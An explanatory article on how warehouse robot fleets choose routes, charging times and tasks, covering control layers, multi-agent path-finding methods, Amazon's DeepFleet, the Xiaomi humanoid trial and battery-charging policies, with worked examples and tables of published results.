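# Safety and oversight of industrial robots that choose their own routes, charging and tasks

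## What these robots decide, and which software decides it

Industrial mobile robots are driverless vehicles that carry goods inside warehouses and factories. They take shelves to a picking station, parts to an assembly line and finished pallets to a loading dock. Warehouses have used them since the 1950s. Early ones followed the magnetic field of wires in the floor, and later ones used magnetic tape, optical strips or lasers, according to a technology roadmap for warehouse robots from MIT. The HelpMate, which carried materials around medical facilities in the 1990s, was the first commercial robot that could sense its surroundings and find its own way. Large sites now run hundreds of vehicles at once, and at many of them software chooses each vehicle's route, charging time and next job while the work is under way. People on the floor need protection that works whatever the software chooses,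 and a small staff needs a way to stay in charge of the software.

Suppose a pallet falls and blocks an aisle. An automated guided vehicle (AGV), which follows a fixed path, stops until somebody clears the pallet. An autonomous mobile robot (AMR), which senses its surroundings and can change its route, goes round the pallet or uses the next aisle. The fleet manager, the software that assigns robots their tasks, routes and charging times, can also leave the stuck vehicle where it is and give its job to another one. Crowding causes a similar problem. In TechTarget's *Smarter robots*, Thomas Ryden of the robotics organisation MassRobotics imagines robots from several vendors all heading for aisle 13 because it is the shortest way, and some of them replanning to avoid the jam.

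A work decision is a robot's choice of route, charging time or next task, such as going around an obstacle, waiting for an aisle to clear or handing over a job. It does not include controlling the motors and brakes to carry out that choice.

The distinction between AGVs and AMRs is less sharp than their names suggest. *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), a specification from the German car industry association VDA, lets one fleet manager run robots of different makes. It separates "line-guided" robots from "freely navigating" ones, but a freely navigating robot must follow a trajectory if the fleet manager sends one, and a line-guided robot may leave its line, within a set corridor, to get past an obstacle.

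In an unscripted fleet, software works out each robot's movements from the state of the floor, rather than following a sequence that someone wrote in advance. This does not mean that the robots choose their own purposes or operate without rules. In VDA's description of fleet setup, people define the routes, one-way streets, loading stations, charging points and waiting positions before the first order goes out. The software need not use machine learning either. A short rule can produce a day's traffic that no engineer could have written out beforehand, because the orders, battery levels and obstructions differ every day.

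### Four layers of control

Orders come from the software that runs the warehouse or production line, outside the robot fleet. *How autonomous robots are managed* (Tomatis, 2023) gives the example of a production system that signals when five pallets of finished goods are ready to leave assembly. Tomatis runs BlueBotics, which sells fleet software, so this is a vendor's account, but the arrangement he describes is ordinary. In a chemical plant, the signal may come from a level sensor in a hopper that needs refilling. This top layer decides what has to move and where, but not which vehicle moves it, and it issues orders at the pace of the business. At one station in the car factory of the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, the line has a 76-second cycle, according to Innovation Post's *Xiaomi ci riesce*.

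The fleet manager takes most of the work decisions. VDA lists its minimum duties:

- assigning orders to robots, and calculating routes for the line-guided ones;
- finding and resolving deadlocks, in which each robot waits for another and none can move;
- sending robots to charge, if necessary in the middle of a transport job;
- holding robots at waiting positions, and temporarily opening areas or changing speed limits;
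- working the doors, gates and lifts along the way.

The specification does not cover routing, priorities or deadlock resolution, so the vendor decides how a fleet manager makes these choices. There is little measured evidence of how quickly it makes them. The MIT roadmap sets a target response time of under one second for task assignment, and its model of a picking trip assumes ten seconds of planning, but neither figure is a measurement. The roadmap also treats a decentralised fleet, with no single manager, as a design option.

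The robot's own navigation software sits below the fleet manager. It works out where the robot is, carries out the route and reports back continuously. Its share of the decisions is growing. Version 3.0 of the specification introduces a new arrangement for more autonomous robots, according to its press release (VDA, 2026). The fleet manager sets waypoints and zones, such as restricted areas, one-way stretches and places that a robot may enter only with explicit permission. The robot plans its own path between the waypoints and can share it so that the fleet manager can still influence traffic.

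Navigation has to be quick because a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second, the average speed the MIT roadmap assumes, covers 15 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The robot has to steer without waiting for a wireless message that may never arrive. Under VDA, a robot that loses its connection keeps its order and carries it out as far as the last point the fleet manager had released.

The safety controller is the lowest layer. It reads the protective sensors and stops the robot within a fraction of a second when something comes too close. It makes no decisions about work, but its stop overrides any instruction from the layers above. Because its failure would raise the risk of injury, it is a safety function, which means the manufacturer has to show that it is reliable. VDA's specification expressly sets no safety requirements, so conforming to it is not evidence that a fleet's brakes are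 reliable.

An invented site illustrates this division. It has 200 mobile robots and one supervisor per shift, who watches the fleet and steps in when needed but does not drive any robot continuously. A pallet has fallen across an aisle, and an AMR carrying a shelf is heading toward it. The example is not based on any company's data, and the times below are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | What it does about the pallet | Time it has |
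|---|---|---|
| Warehouse system | Nothing: the order and its deadline stand | Minutes |
| Fleet manager | Sends other robots round the aisle; gives the job to another robot if this one cannot get through | Seconds |
| Robot's navigation | Slows down and looks for a permitted way past | Tenths of a second |
| Safety controller | Stops the robot if it gets too near the pallet | A fraction of a second, with a limit set in advance |

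If each of the 200 robots takes a new job every ten minutes, the fleet manager assigns 1,200 jobs an hour, or one every three seconds, so the supervisor cannot approve each one individually.

### Four kinds of decision rule

Fleet managers can make the same decision in very different ways, and the simplest is to follow a fixed rule. In Tomatis's account, the fleet manager first rules out vehicles that cannot carry the load or fit the aisles, then usually sends the nearest remaining one with enough charge. Vehicles cross intersections first come, first served by default, but a site can choose to rank them by job priority instead.

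An optimiser written by engineers compares many possible plans and picks the best it can find. The engineers decide whether it minimises metres, seconds, battery charge or some weighting of these. For routes, the MIT roadmap names A*, D* Lite and Dijkstra's algorithm as the three most common methods, all of which search a map for the path that minimises the chosen measure. Commercial fleets run daily on fixed rules and optimisers of this sort. Amazon Robotics' *DeepFleet* (2025) reports that these hand-written methods gave the best results in the field until recently, but that they often struggle to scale once the robots in the calculation have realistic dynamics and physical constraints.

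A trained model learns its behaviour from recorded examples, or from trial and error against a score, instead of following rules written by an engineer. Amazon claims that DeepFleet, its model of fleet traffic, cuts travel time by 10%, but the published tests cover predicting robot movements, not controlling them. Trained models are therefore somewhere between trial and daily use. One very large company says it has them in service, but there is little outside evidence of what they add. DeepFleet learned from the positions, goals and interactions of robots, not from text. Press reports tend to describe it as generative AI, which makes it easy to confuse with chatbots.

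A language model used as a planner would turn an instruction in ordinary words ("clear the returns area before the two o'clock lorry") into a sequence of jobs for the fleet. Researchers have tried this mostly in simulation, and there seems to be no well-documented case of a language model running a commercial fleet from day to day. In ITPro's *Will autonomous robotics leap forward in 2026?*, Paul Miller, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, predicts that investment in language models and other large models will help "fleet orchestration" as well as robots' perception and grasping.

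Real systems combine fixed rules, optimisers and trained models. *DeepFleet* surveys research since 2024 in which a trained model guides a conventional search towards promising plans, so that the search runs faster and finds better solutions than it did alone. People responsible for a fleet have to check each kind of software differently. They can read a fixed rule and say what it will do in a given case. They can read an optimiser's goal and constraints, but they have to run it to learn the answer. They can't read a trained model in either way, so their confidence in it has to come from tests and from limits placed around it.

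### How many robots, and how autonomous

Amazon runs the largest fleet on public record. It announced its millionth robot on 30 June 2025, and Field Technologies Online's *Amazon Launches A New AI Foundation Model To Power Its Robotic Fleet* (2025) reprints the announcement. The Robot Report's *Amazon launches new AI foundation model, deploys 1 millionth robot* (2025) attributes to Amazon the claim that its fleet of industrial mobile robots is the world's largest. In October 2026 Infobae still put the number at over one million, alongside more than 1.5 million employees. Amazon researchers gave a less precise figure in August 2025, "hundreds of thousands" of robots in its fulfilment and sorting warehouses. The figures probably differ because they count different things.

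Not all of these machines are AMRs in the full sense. The robots in *DeepFleet* move between defined floor locations, and Infobae describes Proteus as the first model in the fleet able to move freely near people. Software still makes work decisions for the others, and can change a robot's route, charging and next job from minute to minute even if the robot cannot leave its grid.

Outside Amazon, ITPro reports that the logistics company DHL had passed 500 million warehouse picks with AMRs from the supplier Locus Robotics by June 2024, across 35 sites. But Miller said in January 2026 that "Most physical automation in factories and logistics settings isn't actually 'autonomous' at all." He explains that either a person drives the machine remotely or it follows laboriously programmed instructions with little or no ability to depart from them. He gives no count, and one company's million robots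 do not refute him, because factories contain much other machinery. In the same article, Susanne Bieller, general secretary of the International Federation of Robotics, doubts that buyers lack more intelligent robots. She thinks the real constraint is how well robots connect to warehouse and production systems, which is the link between the top layer and the fleet manager.

### The Xiaomi trial

The most talked-about recent claim of unscripted factory work concerns two humanoid robots in Xiaomi's electric-car factory. In a speeded-up video that Xiaomi published on 3 November 2026, they take flexible side covers for the centre console out of containers brought by autonomous mobile robots (AMRs) and place them in racks in the order the cars come down the line. The counter in the video reaches 8 hours and 5 minutes of working time, with charging breaks after 3 hours 2 minutes and 6 hours 3 minutes.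 Xiaomi says the robots met the station's needs for a full day.

Accounts differ on what the humanoids did when a transport vehicle arrived. According to the Turkish site Webtekno, they readjusted their path and the steps of their movements whenever a vehicle entered the work area. The Russian site iXBT's *Два гуманоидных робота Xiaomi отработали на автомобильном заводе более 8 часов* (2026) reports that they waited while one trolley replaced another. Waiting for a trolley is much simpler than replanning around one, and it is hard to tell which happened more from a film shown at up to a hundred times normal speed. Either response would be part of the robot's control of its own movements, and would not show that a fleet manager redistributed any work.

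Xiaomi uses trained models in its humanoid robots. For an earlier trial in March 2026, ZDNet Korea's *샤오미, 전기차공장에 휴머노이드 로봇 투입* describes a 4.7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, together with a conventional optimising controller that updates in under a millisecond. According to eWeek's *Xiaomi’s New Humanoid Robot Installs Nuts, Sorts Panels in EV Factory Trial*, Xiaomi also said that a large model, rather than preset scripts, controlled its humanoid when it handed bouquets to visitors.

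The result of the November trial remains a company claim, because nobody independent measured it. Xiaomi published no number of parts, success rate, charging time or count of human interventions. The missing count of interventions is a serious gap in an industry where Tesla had people remotely operate its Optimus humanoids at a public event without telling the audience, according to Estado de Minas' *Xiaomi anuncia jornada de oito horas de robô humanoide em fábrica* (2026). In Xiaomi's video, a robot drops a panel, and a third robot, a humanoid torso on wheels, comes to fetch it. Innovation Post reports that in July Xiaomi put the success rate for this same sorting job at 90%, which would mean trouble with about one panel in ten.

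## How a fleet chooses routes and who goes first

Software can find one robot's shortest route across a warehouse almost instantly. With 200 robots, the shortest routes cross, and two robots may meet head-on in a single-lane aisle. The fleet manager therefore has to decide when each robot may use each stretch of floor and which robot waits. Researchers call this problem multi-agent path finding. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) sets out definitions that later work on warehouse robots builds on.

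### The routing problem

The floor becomes a graph, which is a set of positions with a link between any two that a robot can drive between directly. Each robot has a start and a goal. Time advances in equal steps, and at each step a robot either moves along one link or waits. Write pᵢ(t) for the position of robot i at step t. A set of routes is a solution if every robot gets from its start to its goal and two rules hold for every pair of robots i and j at every step:

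- **No sharing.** pᵢ(t) and pⱼ(t) are never the same position.
- **No swapping.** It never happens that pᵢ(t+1) = pⱼ(t) and pⱼ(t+1) = pᵢ(t), because the two robots would have to drive through each other.

A robot may usually enter a position in the same step as another robot leaves it. Some researchers also forbid this, because it only works if the robot in front leaves on time. The textbook problem assumes that it does, and treats robots as points that all move in lockstep at one speed. Stern and colleagues describe several ways to relax these assumptions, including plans with enough slack for any robot to run up to k steps late without causing a conflict.

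In a warehouse, a robot that reaches its goal gets another one. Researchers call this version of the routing problem "lifelong". Each new goal can stop existing routes from working, so the planner has to keep replanning while the robots drive.

There are three common measures of a good plan. Total travel adds up the steps every robot takes to reach its goal, including steps spent waiting. The time of last arrival counts the steps until the last robot reaches its goal. If three robots arrive after 3, 4 and 7 steps, total travel is 14 and the time of last arrival is 7. Neither measure makes much sense when new goals keep coming, so studies of lifelong routing use throughput, the number of goals the fleet reaches in a given period. The business cares about throughput, but throughput can be high even when one job waits for an hour.

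Finding the best plan is NP-hard. In practice, the computing time of every known exact method can become too long to be useful as the fleet grows, so planners for large fleets use good routes that they can find in time.

### Planning in priority order

The simplest shortcut is to rank the robots and plan for them one at a time. The planner keeps a reservation table, a record of which robot holds which position at which step. It finds the shortest route for the top-ranked robot, ignoring the other robots, and enters each position and step in the table. Then, for each remaining robot in order of rank, it finds the quickest route that doesn't conflict with the existing entries and adds that route to the table.

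Suppose a lane has positions 1, 2 and 3, and position 3 is a dead end. The mouth of the lane, M, opens onto positions N, W and S.

```
        N
        |
  W --- M --- 1 --- 2 --- 3
        |
        S
```

Robot A is at 2 and has to reach N. Robot B is at 3 and has to reach S. Robot C is at W and has to fetch something from 3. The planner ranks them A, B, C.

The table is empty when the planner gets to A, so A takes the direct route through 1 and M and arrives at step 3. B can follow one position behind without breaking either rule, and arrives at step 4. C's direct route would put it at M at step 1 and at position 1 at step 2, but B already holds position 1 at step 2. C can't slip past A and B in the lane either. The quickest route left keeps C at W through step 3, moves it to M at step 4 as B leaves, and brings it to position 3 at step 7. The finished table looks like this:

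| Step | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | W |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | W |
| 2 | M | 1 | W |
| 3 | N | M | W |
| 4 | N | S | M |
| 5 | N | S | 1 |
| 6 | N | S | 2 |
| 7 | N | S | 3 |

If the ranking is reversed to C, B, A, the planner routes C first. C's direct route takes it to M at step 1, position 1 at step 2, position 2 at step 3 and position 3 at step 4, where it stays. The planner then tries to route B, which is at position 3 and has to leave by step 4, but the only way out is through C. If B stays put, the two share a position, and if it drives towards the mouth, they have to swap places. A has the same problem at position 2. The planner reports that there is no route, although the table above shows one.

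The failure occurs because the planner chose C's route before considering B and A, so nothing in the search required C to wait three steps at W. The planner did not change the route afterward. *Exploiting Subgraph Structure in Multi-Robot Path Planning* (2011) gives a starker case that no ranking solves, in which two robots have to change places and each must first pull aside for the other. The same paper points out that not revising routes also makes the method fast, because the planner never has to search through combinations of routes.

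*Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2018) proves that some problems can be solved under exactly one ranking of the robots, and that in some of these the planner must also pick the right one of several equally short routes. A planner could try all six rankings of three robots, but 200 robots have far too many to try, a number with 375 digits.

Site designers can avoid the trap through the layout. If every robot can get from its start to its goal without crossing another robot's start or goal, a set of routes exists whatever the ranking. The dead-end lane breaks this condition because C has to drive through A's starting position. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, note that the condition is hard to meet when robots are packed closely together, where it would be most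 useful.

### Borrowed priority

Okumura and colleagues' own remedy is to let one robot pass its priority to another. They took the idea from computing, where an urgent task can get stuck behind a trivial one that holds something it needs. Their planner looks only one step ahead. It takes the robots in order of priority, and each one claims the neighbouring position that brings it closest to its goal. If robot Y claims a position where a lower-ranked robot X is standing, X borrows Y's priority and has to choose its next position at once, before the robots ranked between them can take its ways out. If robot Z occupies X's best way out, Z borrows the priority in turn.

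If the last robot in the chain finds somewhere to go, the whole chain moves. If it is stuck, the planner works back up the chain and tries the next-best position for each robot, which is the "backtracking" in the method's name. Okumura and colleagues' method also changes the ranking over time. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) describes how a robot's priority rises with every step until it reaches its goal, and then drops. Every robot still on its way eventually reaches the top of the ranking, where it can always make the others move out of its way.

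From this, Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot reaches its goal in finite time, however many robots there are. The proof requires every pair of linked positions to lie on a loop. It doesn't show that all the robots will be at their goals at the same moment, but this hardly matters in a warehouse, where a robot that arrives soon leaves again.

The dead-end lane has no loop, and the method also fails there when C ranks highest. By step 2, C has reached position 1 and pushed A back to 2 and B back to 3. C then claims position 2, A has to claim 3, and B has nowhere to go. C stays where it is, and because no robot reaches a goal, the ranking never changes. A second exit from position 3 to the open floor would let B out. The people who map a site can check for loops before the first robot arrives, which makes this guarantee more useful than most.

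The method is very fast. On an ordinary laptop, Okumura and colleagues used it to plan routes for 1,000 robots on a map of 43,151 positions in at most five seconds. However, *winPIBT* (2019), which extends the method, calls the routes' efficiency "underwhelming" and attributes this to looking only one step ahead, which sends a robot into a crowded aisle because the next position happens to be free. A real robot that has to turn on the spot before driving off also will not clear its position in time for the robot behind it, according to *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026).

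### Learning who should go first

A different approach is to keep the reservation table and look for better rankings. In *Learning-guided Prioritized Planning for Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Warehouse Automation*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to produce the rankings. Their paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026. Three of the five authors are at MIT and two are at Symbotic, which builds automated warehouses.

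The software works in a cycle. It first computes the shortest path for each robot from its current position through its queue of goals, ignoring the other robots. The network receives only these paths as input, so it has no information about deadlines or the value of a load. It then ranks the whole fleet by picking robots one at a time, and repeats this to produce several candidate rankings, five in the main tests. A conventional priority planner works out routes 20 steps ahead under each candidate. It keeps the ranking with the best score, which depends on the length of the routes and on how many robots end up without one. The robots drive five steps, and the cycle starts again.

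The network learned by trial and error in simulation. After each round of planning it received a reward, which for N robots was

R = −(1/N) × Σᵢ (dᵢ + 1000 cᵢ + 1000 sᵢ)

Here dᵢ is robot i's average distance to the goals in its queue. The term cᵢ is 1 if the robot's next five steps are all waits, and otherwise 0. The term sᵢ is 1 if the planner found no route for the robot under the chosen ranking, and otherwise 0. A single stalled robot lowers the reward as much as 1,000 positions of extra distance. The formula doesn't count finished jobs, so it uses short distances and few stalls as a proxy. Later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones, so training rewards the network for preventing jams before they form.

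Zheng and colleagues left the robots' moves to a conventional planner partly because networks that steer robots directly had not reliably beaten ordinary search in lifelong routing. A priority planner also needs little computation, because its work grows roughly in proportion to the number of robots. It checks every route against the table, so a poor ranking from the network wastes time but doesn't put two robots in the same place. In MIT News' *AI system learns to keep warehouse robot traffic running smoothly*, the senior author, Cathy Wu, says that a well-chosen expert method makes the learning task far simpler.

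When even the best candidate leaves some robot without a route, a repair routine goes through the robots in random order and inserts waits until no robots collide. This prevents collisions within the planned steps but does not guarantee progress. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that robots could stall in a ring or keep circling without getting anywhere. On the crowded Symbotic-style map with 120 robots, 97% of planning rounds needed the repair.

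### What the 25 percent gain measures

The paper's main result is a 25% average gain in throughput over the same planner with random rankings. MIT News describes the 25% more broadly, as a gain over traditional algorithms as well as a random search. The table gives the average number of goals each robot reached in simulated runs of 800 steps. Every method had one second of computing time per planning round.

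| Method | Amazon-style map, 80 robots | Amazon-style map, 120 robots | Symbotic-style map, 80 robots | Symbotic-style map, 120 robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rankings | 31.8 | 25.6 | 18.4 | 11.3 |
| Random rankings, same planner | 30.9 | 21.7 | 16.5 | 8.2 |
| WPPL | 29.7 | 23.6 | 16.3 | 10.1 |
| Priority-based search | 22.1 | 3.4 | 20.8 | 1.8 |
| Priority inheritance | 21.2 | 16.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |

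WPPL, which won a 2023 competition for robot routing, makes a quick first plan by priority inheritance and then improves it piece by piece. Priority-based search decides who goes first only where two routes conflict, instead of starting from a full ranking. Priority-based search beat the learned method by 13% on the Symbotic-style map with 80 robots, but its performance collapsed when the floor filled up. The learned rankings held up much better in crowds, which is the study's strongest result. They beat random rankings by 3% on the roomier map with 80 robots and by 38% on the crowded map with 120.

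A warehouse operator doesn't have to run 120 robots if fewer work better, as they did on the Symbotic-style map, where the fleet as a whole finished more jobs with 100. Zheng and colleagues also compared the methods with each at its own best number of robots and planning distance. The learned method still came first, but its lead over the best rival shrank to 6% on the Amazon-style map and 4% on the Symbotic-style one. That lead may still be worth having, as Zheng told MIT News that even two or three percent matters a great deal in a giant warehouse.

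All of this happened in simulation. The Symbotic-style map has the shape of a real warehouse but not its exact dimensions, and the simulated robots move in synchronized steps, as in the textbook problem. The network works on a rearranged layout, but not on a map of a different size. Zheng and colleagues leave random delays and fleets of thousands of robots to future work. MIT News, in its own words, describes the system as "still far away from real-world deployment". Symbotic funded the research, along with a grant from the US National Science Foundation and AI Singapore that the MIT News article doesn't mention.

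The simulations also show how the network eases a jam. Zheng and colleagues let the planner run with random rankings until robots had clogged a narrow aisle, then switched the network on. It gave high priority to robots deep in the jam and low priority to those at its edge. Some robots at the edge then backed away from their goals, which would look broken to someone watching the floor. This opened a passage, and they drove on once the others were through.

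### DeepFleet predicts traffic

Amazon Robotics had something that the MIT group lacked, which was years of records from working warehouses. *DeepFleet* describes four models trained on these records to forecast what a fleet will do next. Each robot's state consists of its position, its heading, its goal and whether it is carrying anything. From there it can drive forward, turn, load or unload, or wait. The four designs differ mainly in how much of the floor they take in:

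- The **robot-centric** model predicts one robot's next action from its recent history and its surroundings, including the 30 nearest robots. It trained on about 5 million robot-hours of data.
- The **robot-floor** model combines each robot's history with a snapshot of the entire floor, and had about 700,000 robot-hours.
- The **image-floor** model treats the floor as a picture with one pixel per position and predicts the next frame, as a video model would. It had about 3 million robot-hours.
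- The **graph-floor** model works on the same kind of graph as the routing problem and passes information along its links. It had about 2 million robot-hours.

For the test, Amazon's researchers held back seven days of data from seven warehouse floors that were not used in training. Each model forecast the movements of all the robots for the next 60 seconds, using each prediction to make the next one. The researchers then compared the forecasts with the robots' actual movements.

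One of their measures is the average distance between a robot's predicted and real paths, after lining the two up in time as well as possible. Another is the congestion delay error, which is how far the forecast congestion delay is from the real value, as a percentage of the real value. Congestion delay is the share of travel time that robots lose to one another, (actual time − free-flow time) ÷ actual time, where free-flow time is how long the trips would take if robots could pass through each other.

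| Model | Size (parameters) | Position error | Congestion delay error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot-centric | 97 million | 8.7 m | 3.4% |
| Robot-floor | 840 million | 16.1 m | 9.6% |
| Graph-floor | 13 million | 10.8 m | 14.2% |
| Image-floor | 900 million | 25.0 m | 186.6% |

If robots on a floor lose 20% of their time because of other robots, a 3.4% error means a forecast of about 19.3% or 20.7%, and a 186.6% error means a forecast of about 57%. The image-floor model was the largest of the four and clearly the worst, and its forecasts showed robots jumping across the floor from one second to the next. The robot-centric model did best on most measures, although the robot-floor model was better at predicting when robots would load and unload. The researchers warn against comparing the models directly because they differ in size and training data as well as design. They still conclude that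 a model works better when it builds its representation of the floor from local interactions than when it processes the whole floor at once.

The best model predicts how much congestion there will be well, but is much less accurate about where each robot will go. An error of 8.7 metres is enough to put a robot in the wrong aisle. A forecast that far off would be acceptable for a congestion warning but useless for reserving floor space. The robot-centric forecasts depend on a reservation rule of their own. Each simulated robot tries to reserve the positions its predicted action needs, and waits if another robot already has them.

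None of this tests the 10% cut in travel time that Amazon claims. *DeepFleet* presents adaptive routing and rescheduling as future uses, and it does not compare travel times with and without the model on similar floors with similar orders. The claim could still be true. If robots lost 20% of their travel time to delays caused by one another, the model would have to remove about half of that delay.

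### Why did that robot give way?

Suppose robot 114 at the invented site stops for 40 seconds at the entrance to a lane while carrying an urgent order. How much the supervisor can find out about why it stopped depends on the planner.

Under plain priority planning, the reservation table shows her exactly why robot 114 waited. Robot 31 ranked higher, so it held position 1. She can run the planner again with 114 ranked first to see what would have changed. The ranking itself may follow a rule, such as longest journey first, or the software may have drawn it at random, in which case there is no further reason why 31 ranked higher.

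Priority inheritance is harder to follow, because a robot's own rank no longer explains what it does. Robot 114 may have moved aside for robot 31, which had inherited priority from robot 87 further down the aisle. Each transfer is easy to understand but brief, so nobody can reconstruct the chain afterwards unless the software logs every transfer as it happens.

With the MIT and Symbotic method, she could still read the ranking, the candidates' scores and the routes. She could also rule out the order's urgency as an explanation, because the network never had that information. But she couldn't tell why the network ranked robot 31 above robot 114. Zheng and colleagues averaged 100 rankings at selected moments and showed that robots in crowded areas tend to rank high, which supports a guess about why robot 31 ranked high but doesn't confirm it. The network also draws its rankings partly by chance,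 so the same floor can produce a different ranking on another run. The wait may also have come from the repair routine, which handles robots in random order. A useful log would therefore mark the waits that the repair routine added and store the random numbers behind each plan so that an engineer can replay it.

She could not answer her question with DeepFleet, as Amazon has described it. Its robot-centric model gives a probability for each action that robot 114 might take next, based on what other robots did in similar traffic. She could infer from a high probability of waiting that the wait was normal for that traffic, but not which robot had the right of way or why.

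Using a ranking that people can read may reduce performance less than it seems. Zheng and colleagues also tested a rule that gives priority to the robot with the longest way to go. When the network and the rule each produced one candidate ranking, the network did far better on the Amazon-style map with 120 robots, at 22.7 goals per robot against 17.7 for the rule. On the Symbotic-style map the two were close. The network was slightly ahead with 80 and with 120 robots, and the rule was ahead with 100, at 14.0 goals against 13.3, though results varied so much between runs that this difference may be chance.

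## How a fleet decides when to charge and which task comes first

Robots can't carry loads while they charge, so a fleet manager's charging schedule also determines how many robots are available to work. Researchers have studied this much less than routing. *Job Scheduling with Battery Recharging Constraints* (2026) cites a survey by Fragapane and colleagues, who found that fewer than 4% of planning papers on mobile robots deal explicitly with battery limits.

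### When a robot may accept a job

A robot may accept a job only if its battery can cover three things:

charge now ≥ energy for the job + energy to reach a charger + reserve

The energy for a job includes the empty drive to the pickup point. Suppose the robots at the example site use 20 percentage points of charge per hour, or one point every three minutes. A nine-minute job uses 3 points, and the three-minute drive from there to a charger uses 1 more. If a robot must keep 15 points in reserve, it needs at least 19% charge to accept this job.

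Many fleets use a single battery threshold instead of the sum. Colling, Oehler and Furmans (2019), in *Battery Charging Strategies for AGV Systems*, require it to be high enough that a vehicle can always finish an order and still reach a charger. If the longest job at the invented site and the drive to a charger together use 5 percentage points of charge, a threshold of 20% is high enough for every job, but it also sends some robots to charge when they could have done another short job first. Wagenblatt (2022), in *Algorithm Comparison for Autonomous Mobile Robots Scheduling*, used two thresholds in one of his simulated fleets, 10% for a robot carrying goods and 30% for an empty one, so that charging would not delay a delivery already under way.

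The reserve covers whatever the estimate leaves out, such as a detour, a jam or a busy charger. It also has to allow for battery wear. A 15-point reserve gives 45 minutes of driving on a new battery, but 36 minutes on one that has lost a fifth of its capacity.

### Three charging policies

The simplest policy is to send a robot to charge when its battery falls below a set level, often 20%. *Review of Autonomous Mobile Robots for the Warehouse Environment* (2024) points out that robots then go to charge regardless of demand, so too many may be charging when orders surge.

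A second policy is to charge robots during pauses in their work. In *Frequent dwell charging cuts robot battery weight*, O'Shei (2026) reports an argument for it from Ben Waters, chief executive of the wireless charger maker WiBotic. Waters argues that letting robots run down to 20% and then cross the building to recharge works with five robots but causes gridlock with forty. He would rather charge them during the ten-second pauses that already occur in picking and loading. This is a vendor's argument, and O'Shei reports no measurements to support it.

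Such short pauses are enough only if the charger is fast enough. A robot at the invented site regains 80 points in an hour, so a ten-second pause gives it about 0.2 points. If it does six jobs an hour and pauses at both ends of each, it regains less than 3 of the 20 points it uses in that hour. The chargers would have to be about seven times faster to keep the robot running on these pauses alone.

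The third policy uses forecast demand to schedule charging before busy periods. Addverb, a robot maker, uses a simple version that sends its robots to charge when demand is low. *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2026) plans jobs, charging times and access to chargers together, with the heaviest penalty on lateness. Its test cases have at most 12 robots and 120 jobs, and the robots at its invented site finish 120 jobs in well under ten minutes.

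Bischoff, Rinciog and Meyer (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for AMR Charging Decisions*, compared several charging policies in a simulation of a real warehouse for paper products, with 40 robots, 3 chargers and 89 days of actual orders. They also tested an interruption rule, which sends any charging robot with more than 50% charge back to work when an order is waiting and no robot is free. The table gives the average time from an order's arrival to its completion, in seconds.

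| Policy | Without interruption | With interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Charge at 20%, up to the best fixed level | 715 | 628 |
| Charge less when orders are waiting, fully when none are | 702 | 685 |
| Charge whenever no work is waiting | 1,223 | 710 |
| Best trained model | 589 | 582 |

Charging in idle moments did badly because a robot that started charging in a quiet minute stayed until its battery was full, even if orders came in. The interruption rule recovered most of the lost performance. It also closed about two-thirds of the gap between the best simple policy and the best trained model, which makes it a good compromise for a site whose staff want charging rules they can read.

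None of these policies used an explicit forecast, although the trained models received the hour and the day of the week and could learn the usual busy times from them. In one of Wagenblatt's simulated warehouses, a wave of orders arrived after seven hours, and lateness rose sharply under all seven scheduling methods. He concluded that a charging policy that responds to current and expected load would probably suit such a site best, but he did not test one.

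### When every battery runs low at once

Suppose each of the 200 robots runs for 4 hours, from 100% down to 20%, and then charges for 1 hour. Each robot spends a fifth of its time charging, so the site needs 200 ÷ 5 = 40 chargers on average. Now suppose all the robots start full at 06:00 and share a charging threshold of 20%. They all reach it at 10:00, but only 40 can charge at once, so a group of 40 starts charging every hour from 10:00 to 14:00. The last group starts four hours late, and no robots are working between 10:00 and 11:00.

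Staggered thresholds keep the robots from all needing to charge at once. The fleet manager divides them into five groups and, for the first charge only, sends the groups at 84%, 68%, 52%, 36% and 20% battery. The first group charges from 06:48 to 07:00, the second from 07:36 to 08:00, and the fifth from 10:00 to 11:00. Because the groups finish an hour apart, they also run low an hour apart, so they can all use the 20% threshold from then on.

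| Time | Robots working, shared threshold | Robots working, staggered thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00–10:00 | 200 | 160 to 200 |
| 10:00–11:00 | 0 | 160 |
| 11:00–12:00 | 40 | 160 |
| 12:00–13:00 | 80 | 160 |
| 13:00–14:00 | 120 | 160 |
| 14:00–15:00 | 160 | 160 |

Over the nine hours, the fleet does 1,200 robot-hours of work with the shared threshold and 1,520 with the staggered ones. The pile-up at the chargers also staggers the robots, since they leave an hour apart, but it will happen again the next morning if the whole fleet charges fully overnight.

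Colling and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated eight-hour day based on a real car factory. Six vehicles started fully charged, shared a charging threshold of 30%, and had 384 transports to complete. They all went to charge at the same time, and on average 44 transports finished late. Every vehicle had its own charger, so queues for chargers did not cause the delays. The shared threshold gave the highest average number of available vehicles of the three strategies tested, but transports were late because that number fell to zero at one point in the day.

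Their first remedy sets the threshold according to how many vehicles are available:

threshold = (m − 1) × u ÷ n + s

Here n is the number of vehicles, m the number not charging, u the usable charge and s the safety level. (The five thresholds at the invented site come from this formula, with groups in place of vehicles.) The formula cut late transports to 0.02 per run, but the vehicles charged about 36 times in the day instead of 6. The second remedy compares vehicles' positions in the charging cycle and sends a vehicle to charge early if its position is too close to another's. No transports were late, and the vehicles charged only about 10 times. The published energy use, 0.0015% per metre, is probably a misprint, because at that rate no vehicle would have run low during the day.

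A site can also reserve chargers, as it does floor space for routes. In Wagenblatt's simulation, each robot reserves a time slot at a particular charger, with 20 seconds added because traffic makes its arrival time uncertain. At the invented site, evenly spread bookings would start 90 seconds apart. A booking also determines which charger the fleet manager uses in the energy condition.

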